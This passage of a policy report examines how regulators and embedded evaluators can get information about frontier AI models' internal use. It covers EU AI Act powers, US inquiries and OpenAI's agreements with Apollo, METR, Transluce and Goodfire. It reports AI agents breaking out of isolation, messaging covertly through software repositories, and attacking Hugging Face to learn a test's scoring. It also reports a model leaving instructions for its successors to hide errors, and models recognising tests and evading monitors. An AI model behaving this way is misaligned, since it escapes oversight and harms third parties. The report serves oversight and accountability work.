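California requires companies to report on internal use, but the requirements are weak. A company must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state receives one only if the company has made an assessment. The company's published framework must at least explain how it assesses these risks, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The summaries can also be slow to arrive. A company that sent its summary on 30 June and discovered a breakout on 20 July could wait until 30 September, 72 days after the discovery, to send the next one. The Act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but for the summaries it requires only a confidential channel and strict limits on who may read them.

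Some objections to reporting on internal models are practical. An unreleased model is often a company's next product, and a government file describing the abilities and weaknesses of several such models would be an attractive target for spies. Unlike release, which happens on a particular day, internal use starts gradually and involves many versions of a model, so legislators would have to decide which versions companies must report. Requiring reports on all of them could overwhelm an emergency office that may have few people able to assess the reports.

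Klonick (2026) is sceptical for a different reason. She thinks self-serving hype about AI going rogue is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. If the main failure in July was poor security, for instance, then rules on how companies isolate their tests would do more good than reports on what their models can do. But the case for a duty to report breakouts does not depend on their cause, because regulators need the facts to find out whether it was a careless set-up, an unusually persistent model, or both.

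Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing information about internal models than to sending it to a few officials, and California and Illinois have already chosen the second approach. Deciding which versions to cover is harder. A rule could require a summary when a company first uses a model for substantial internal work, and again when the model's capabilities change markedly, much as California already requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model after release. The company would still decide what counts as substantial, a weakness the incident rules share.

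California's November recommendations would require developers to add to these reports how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, which happens almost entirely inside the company. This figure would be harder to check than training compute, because a reviewer would have to rely on the developer to say which experiments its staff had run and which its models had run on their own. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes giving the state power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but the recommendations were not yet law when Wiblin wrote that month.

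## Official powers to demand information

Standing disclosure duties cover only the events that legislators anticipated. If officials suspect something else, or doubt what a company has reported, they have to request information. The EU has the most detailed procedure for questioning AI developers, which starts with an optional conversation and can end in a fine. American authorities use older and more general powers.

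### From a conversation to a formal request

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Before sending a formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A company cannot be fined for saying little in this dialogue, but officials can use it to learn what records exist before deciding which to demand.

The Commission can demand documentation that the AI Act already requires the provider to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The additional information could include internal emails or transcripts of failed tests. The Commission has to connect each demand to compliance.

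Under Article 91, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Article doesn't fix the length of the deadline. Someone authorized to represent the company must answer. A lawyer may do so, but under the European Commission's text the company remains fully responsible for what the lawyer sends.

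The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. If the panel wants to formally demand information from a company, it must submit a reasoned request to the Commission, which may make the demand if it is proportionate and the panel needs the information for its work. The panel's expertise is valuable because the AI Office is small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect.

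### When the Commission tests the model itself

If the answers are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can do this without first finding the company's information insufficient.

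*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code, and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. Access may include everything the provider's own employees can do. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, which matters for tests that use millions of tokens per attempt. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't learn the test questions from the queries.

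The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Organisations that have experience testing frontier models often gained it by working with developers, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between an experienced expert and one with no ties to the industry.

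The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission would not say which model versions it planned to test.

### Measures and fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then ask a provider to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

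A provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, these fines apply when a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the EU AI Act's rules, ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a requested measure.

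*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling on fines, 1% or €7.5 million, for failing to answer a request or refusing access, but Article 101 contains no such lower tier. The figures match those in Article 99(5), which Mondaq cites for misleading information that providers of AI systems give to national authorities or to the bodies that certify their products.

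For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for a bad answer is €600 million under Article 101, but would be €200 million under Christoph's lower ceiling. With the lower ceiling, a company that had seriously broken the rules might risk the smaller fine for a bad answer rather than confess and risk the larger one. Equal ceilings remove much of that temptation, but some remains because a company pays nothing for a breach that officials never discover, and the actual fine depends on the gravity and duration of the offence.

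Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the offence to impose the fine, but each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. It can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used these powers on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

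One set went to developers of the most advanced models. It covered model theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring after release, the physical protection of the companies' infrastructure, and what they had done about evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties, writes Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Commissioner Virkkunen told TVN24 that the models had become so advanced that evaluating them took a great deal of expertise and enough time.

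The question about evaluators' recommendations is probably the most useful of these, because a company can describe generous access for outside testers and then ignore what they find. If it has to say what it did about each recommendation, the Commission can compare its answer with the evaluators' account.

The other set concerned copyright and the public summary of training content that the Act requires. According to Mondaq, it went to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Copyright holders can use these summaries to check whether a company may have used their work, and privacy regulators can use them to help judge whether a model may have learned from sensitive data.

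*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no training data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish them began. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five summaries from other developers and judged that four met the Act's standard, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model did not. Small teams had managed to publish summaries, so the work involved is unlikely to explain why the largest companies had not. The researchers suspect that these companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission couldn't enforce it, while disclosing as little as possible to competitors and the public. A missing summary is not always a breach, however, because models released before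 August 2025 have a transitional period.

### Who received them and what followed

Sources differ on how many companies received requests. Mondaq and Nemko Digital report that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told TVN24 that about ten companies had received questions on security and about 20 on copyright. Borak and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) both give "more than 30" as the total, which roughly fits her figures, so that number probably covers both sets of requests.

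The recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission initially named none of them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, but none had replied by publication, according to Nemko Digital. Virkkunen said some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

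Before the powers took effect, Christoph noted that companies could expect more trust if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice and more requests if they had not. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed but still received requests, and the summer's security incidents seem to have outweighed their signatures.

Mätzler writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could give the impression that answering was optional. Mondaq explains that answering is optional for simple requests about AI systems, the finished products built on models. A company that does reply risks a fine if the information is incorrect or misleading. For the models themselves, Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 makes no exception for simple requests.

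Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that on 11 October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 of the companies, and that a request does not in itself establish a breach. The answers are confidential. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before its deadline, but the Commission has not said whether any did. It has announced no formal proceedings, model evaluations or fines as a result of the requests.

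### American and Australian inquiries

The United States has no federal law that lets an agency question developers specifically about the risks of frontier models, so agencies use general powers. The Federal Trade Commission enforces laws against unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships.

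When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders know little about its questions.

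The FTC's legal remit limits what it can ask. If a company advertised a model as safe, the FTC could ask for the test results behind the claim. The agency would find it harder to justify questions about a dangerous ability that the company had never mentioned to customers and that had harmed nobody. The European Commission can ask about such an ability directly, because the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess it.

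Congressional committees can investigate any subject on which Congress could legislate, even without suspecting a violation, and they can subpoena documents and witnesses. Inquiries often start with a letter from one member, which a company may legally ignore. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

Refusing to comply with a subpoena can be a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can continue after the public has lost interest in the subject. Developers may be more wary of committees than of regulators, because a committee can publish what it receives. But a public hearing can make a company answer a question it would have avoided in a letter.

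A foreign legislature has less power over an American company, such as the one an Australian parliamentary inquiry questioned in October 2026. Australian committees can summon people in Australia and order them to produce documents, but they can't readily enforce such orders against executives or records in California. Even where an order can be enforced, the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 caps a corporation's fine for contempt of Parliament at A$25,000. A company of that size would answer mainly to protect its reputation and in the hope of influencing future legislation. The EU has more leverage because it can withdraw a model from a large market.

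### Knowing what to ask

All these authorities have the same difficulty, whatever penalties they can impose. An official who demands information has to describe what she wants, so she has to know or guess that it exists. The company's answer is legally complete if it supplies what she described. It can therefore answer truthfully and completely without disclosing anything she didn't ask about.

Suppose the Commission asks a developer what access it gives outside evaluators. The developer truthfully replies that three organisations each had two weeks to query its latest model. It doesn't mention that it refused a fourth organisation's request for access to the weights, or that one of the three tested an earlier version. The Commission would learn more by asking for every access request in the past year, the developer's response to each, and the version each evaluator tested.

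An official could write the better question without inside information, because she only needs to suspect that developers sometimes refuse. Knowing how the industry works can partly make up for not knowing what happened at a particular company, but it helps less with something new. For example, etailment reports that OpenAI's agents apparently used RubyGems, a public site for sharing code, to communicate before they broke into Hugging Face. Before July, an official would have had little reason to ask whether a company's agents were messaging one another there.

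Press accounts of the August questions suggest a similar gap. The accounts mention monitoring after a model's release, but one of the models in the July attack was unreleased. If the Commission's actual wording has the same limit, a company could answer that question fully without mentioning how its internal models behave. The additional questions about systemic risk may close this gap, but the Commission has not published them.

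Officials could request all the tests a company has ever run on a model, so they would not need to know about each one. But the company would still decide what counts as a test and whether an early version counts as the same model. Such a broad demand might also exceed what the Commission needs to assess compliance, which would give the company grounds to object. If the company did comply, a few dozen safety staff might receive hundreds of thousands of transcripts and miss an important one.

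The ban on misleading answers offers some protection. In the example, the Commission could argue that listing three evaluators without mentioning the refusal gave a false impression. The developer would reply that the question was only about access it had given. Nobody has tested this part of the Act in court, so the outcome is uncertain. The Commission would also have to find out about the refusal first.

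The Commission may learn what to ask about through confidential channels that the AI Office has opened for employees of AI companies and for businesses that build products on their models. An employee who knows the name and date of a test can help the Commission ask a precise question. Incident reports help too. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, so the Commission had something specific to ask about.

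Officials can also base follow-up questions on earlier answers, but this takes time. The Commission was still reviewing the first replies 48 days after it sent the requests. At that rate, three rounds of questions would take nearly five months, longer than the gap between METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

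## Testing and embedded review by agreement

An evaluator who works inside a company can read a transcript, ask the engineer who ran the test what went wrong, and request another transcript the same afternoon. A regulator working by letter may need months for the same exchange. But evaluators can work inside a company only if the developer agrees, and the developer can set conditions on which models they see, whom they talk to and what they publish.

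Developers agree to let government institutes test their models before release. In 2026, some also began to let private evaluators work on their premises.

### What government testers receive

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, routinely tests advanced models before release on a voluntary basis, Mint reports. Its American counterpart, CAISI, relies on agreements with five developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with both bodies.

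OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training. Early checkpoints let testers start before the model is finished, but testers also need the launch candidates because the model may change in the meantime.

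The UK institute also receives tools that the public does not. From May 2025 it tried each week to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises a post by OpenAI. On this schedule, OpenAI can repair a weakness and the institute can attack the repaired version a few days later. SecureBio, by comparison, had one week with the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5.

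### The White House's request to go first

Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. The institute did not test Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. American testers received the model. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to it.

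On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company responded to ITPro before it published its article.

| Model | Launch in September 2026 | Pre-release testing by the UK institute |
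|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | From 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly held back until US testing |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly held back until US testing |

A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, it also covered Astra, and the UK institute presumably tested that model after the Americans did. Mint treats the absence of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was following the request. Earlier that month, British officials had given the Financial Times a different explanation, a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The public evidence does not show whether Anthropic made that decision alone.

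Under the request, the UK institute would only have to wait, but it could then lose the chance to influence a release. Trump's June order encourages companies to give the US government 30 days with a model before public release. If American testers use all 30 days and the company shares the model with the institute only afterwards, British testers will receive it on the same day as everyone else. They could still find a dangerous flaw, but the public would already have the model.

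The White House says it wants to review the models and secure American systems before partners see them. That makes some sense for models that find software vulnerabilities, because defenders need time to repair their systems and a model could leak from any organisation that has access. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the UK institute's experience would help find weaknesses in that software sooner.

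The British government can do little about the delay except negotiate, because no British law compels a developer to submit a model. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access under the AI Act.

### An unpublished framework

Companies the White House has not briefed know even less about how American testing works. In August 2026, according to Semafor, administration officials briefed a handful of technology firms on a new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. The officials said the government would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

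People in the industry worried that firms that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The White House did not tell Semafor why it was keeping the framework private.

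Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and questions about military vulnerabilities may be classified. But a framework for reviews would normally also cover which models qualify, how long testing takes, what the developer hands over and what happens if the results are bad. Publishing those terms would not help anyone cheat. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether "tested by the US government" means a few days of queries or a month with the safeguards switched off. By contrast, the EU regulation on access to models is public.

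The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The same office had reportedly asked for American testers to go before British ones.

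### Why evaluators wanted to be inside

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described outside assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about their capabilities and safeguards. After the July attack on Hugging Face, this description looked too narrow. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, argued on 29 September that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught what happened, because it arose much earlier in development.

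Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limitations of such tests. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but its point about procedures is hard to dispute.

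Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to taking that step whatever its rivals did. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment.

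"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because an accountant at OpenAI presumably can't read the training code. In October, METR suggested a better standard, under which outside experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

On 22 September, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to admit outside groups during training as well as before launch, but had not yet named a partner or set terms of access.

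A week later Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI says it agreed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. That is much less than Altman had promised, since an auditor could assess many controls from documents and a few interviews.

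### METR's work inside the companies

METR already had some experience working with developers' internal information. Starting in February 2026, it ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, according to Foxxe Labs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*.

In a later, deeper review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August and was separate from their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied on site and used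 OpenAI devices that never left the building.

OpenAI received a full 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not say independently what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not tell how much was missing. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

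### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. That week California sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. The first assessments cover alignment (how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and the safeguards on models during training and internal use.

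| Evaluator | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
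| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's software |

Goodfire's project is the least like a review. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to debug and improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says the project looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which at least suggests that it values its independence.

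### What Apollo may see and what it will assess

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. OpenAI had already found something similar while training GPT-5.6 Sol. The model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

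Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The reinforcement learning results, including the model's reasoning and reward for each attempt, are the useful records for checking the claim about training. Apollo will see these for the agreed models and can also query intermediate checkpoints. Suppose a model made mistakes in 1,000 attempts at a task, earning an average reward of 0.4 in the 600 where it admitted the mistake and 0.7 in the 400 where it concealed it. That training would push the model towards concealing mistakes, whatever the developers intended. An outsider who only queried the finished model might notice the habit but would struggle to show what caused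 it.

The claim about evaluations shares a weakness with most safety tests, since a model that behaves well may do so because it recognised the test. Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

Internal use is even harder to review. OpenAI's description of the first stage includes its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but this leaves out any attempts the monitors missed. To look for those, Apollo would need a random sample of sessions that no monitor flagged. By Srivastava's formula, it would need about 30,000 clean sessions to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Six people would each have to read about 60 sessions a day for the whole four months. In practice they would delegate most of the reading to AI agents, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, with mixed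 results.

If the claim about detection fails, the evidence for the claim about internal use becomes much weaker, because a clean monitoring record means little when a model can hide its reasoning from the monitors. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and a second on evaluations, internal use and detection, so readers should be able to judge the claims about internal use and detection together.

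The agreement gives Apollo access only for agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. That promise is valuable, but the intellectual property exception could arguably cover nearly everything about how a company trains a model. An evaluator who cannot see a document also has difficulty showing that the company withheld it for the wrong reason.

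### Redaction and attestation

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

Suppose Apollo concludes that training rewarded a model for concealing mistakes, and its main evidence is the rule OpenAI used to score the model's attempts. OpenAI could have the rule removed as a trade secret. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that its strongest evidence is missing from the public version, so readers would know what they were taking on trust. METR and Redwood could not tell their readers as much in October.

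Under a separate rule, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that his team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it slowed down training. If the monitoring records show the two-week gap, Apollo can publish the finding without OpenAI's help. If Apollo can't get the records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's statement. OpenAI may do so. If it refuses, Apollo can report that the company declined to attest to something relevant to its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was in doubt, but probably not what. OpenAI could also have an innocent reason to refuse, such as the engineer having misremembered the dates.

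The rule protects both sides from publishing a mistaken remark as fact. It also produces a statement that OpenAI is accountable for. A false attestation might well break California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, while an engineer's offhand comment probably would not.

However, asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what someone has said. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo must keep a record of formal conversations and that Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees. If the list of authorised people is short, OpenAI could often use these records to guess who made a remark. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the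 dismissals were fair, other employees may now tell outside evaluators less.

### Different terms for Transluce and METR

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its review in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's post-training alignment tests, which look for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in models that have been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They may also run some of their own tests. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how that affected its conclusions. This should be useful to other reviewers because refused requests are not normally made public.

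Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

The public version leaves out results about unreleased models, which the agreement forbids Transluce to publish. Transluce will test at least one such model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in a model like the unreleased one in the July attack, the committee would learn of it, but the public would not unless OpenAI released the model or chose to disclose the finding. Transluce promises to follow a published standard for evaluators' working conditions and plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

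METR chooses its own priorities within a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. This run is a sensible place to start because it probably involves one of OpenAI's most capable models, but METR can't use it to find out whether similar problems appeared elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two have yet to settle the scope.

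### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Transluce considers the pilot worthwhile but says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and critics of the agreements object more strongly.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She says the evaluators have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

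Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and gives each evaluator different terms. The magazine is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support most of the facts it cites. Thezvi welcomes the pilots as a voluntary step with credible partners, but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Thezvi also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

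OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to OpenAI, evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can obtain statements from the company about things they learn informally. Reuters has reported that AI companies also worry that evaluators might take secrets to rivals.

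The lack of standards is a good reason to start with pilots, but it doesn't explain the gap between the terms and the pledge, because Altman made the pledge when there were no standards either. Some of the limits would also be compatible with employee-like access, since companies screen their own staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, and many employees can't see every project.

The restriction on conversations is harder to reconcile with the pledge. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An ordinary employee can hear about a problem in casual conversation, but evaluators who can talk freely only to people the company has chosen struggle to know what to ask for, much as the officials in Brussels do.

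The dispute became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, its transcripts, its monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

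Both descriptions may be accurate. Chen confirmed that the access concerned OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is one stage of one model's training. Apollo could learn a lot from the run's records about whether that stage rewarded subversion, but very little about what OpenAI's models have done during internal use. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it always planned to do the assessment in phases. How much Apollo can conclude therefore depends on whether OpenAI expands Apollo's access during the four months.

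Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If Nightingale is right, Apollo can at least tell the public which questions it could not assess and why. As of 5 December, Apollo's final report had no publication date, and Transluce's six weeks will run into January 2027.

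## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Before OpenAI signed its November agreements, it had let outsiders examine its records on much narrower terms. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking test at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and, in unusual detail, what OpenAI did and did not let them see.

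### Seven questions and a week of records

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Which models took part, and did staff use them for anything besides testing? What instructions did the agents have? What did they do, and in what order? What was their reasoning? Did they try to conceal their actions? Did they work together? Did the test, ExploitGym, contribute to the misbehaviour?

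OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. It was reasonable to add, because the test requires an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw, which is impossible in an estimated 30–40% of the programs, and agents given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat. But the agreement did not allow the investigators to ask how the behaviour had arisen in training, so they could examine how much the test was to blame but not how much the training was. They also could not consider whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

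OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the software store through which the agents communicated, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Almost all the records that the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so in practice the review covered one week. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

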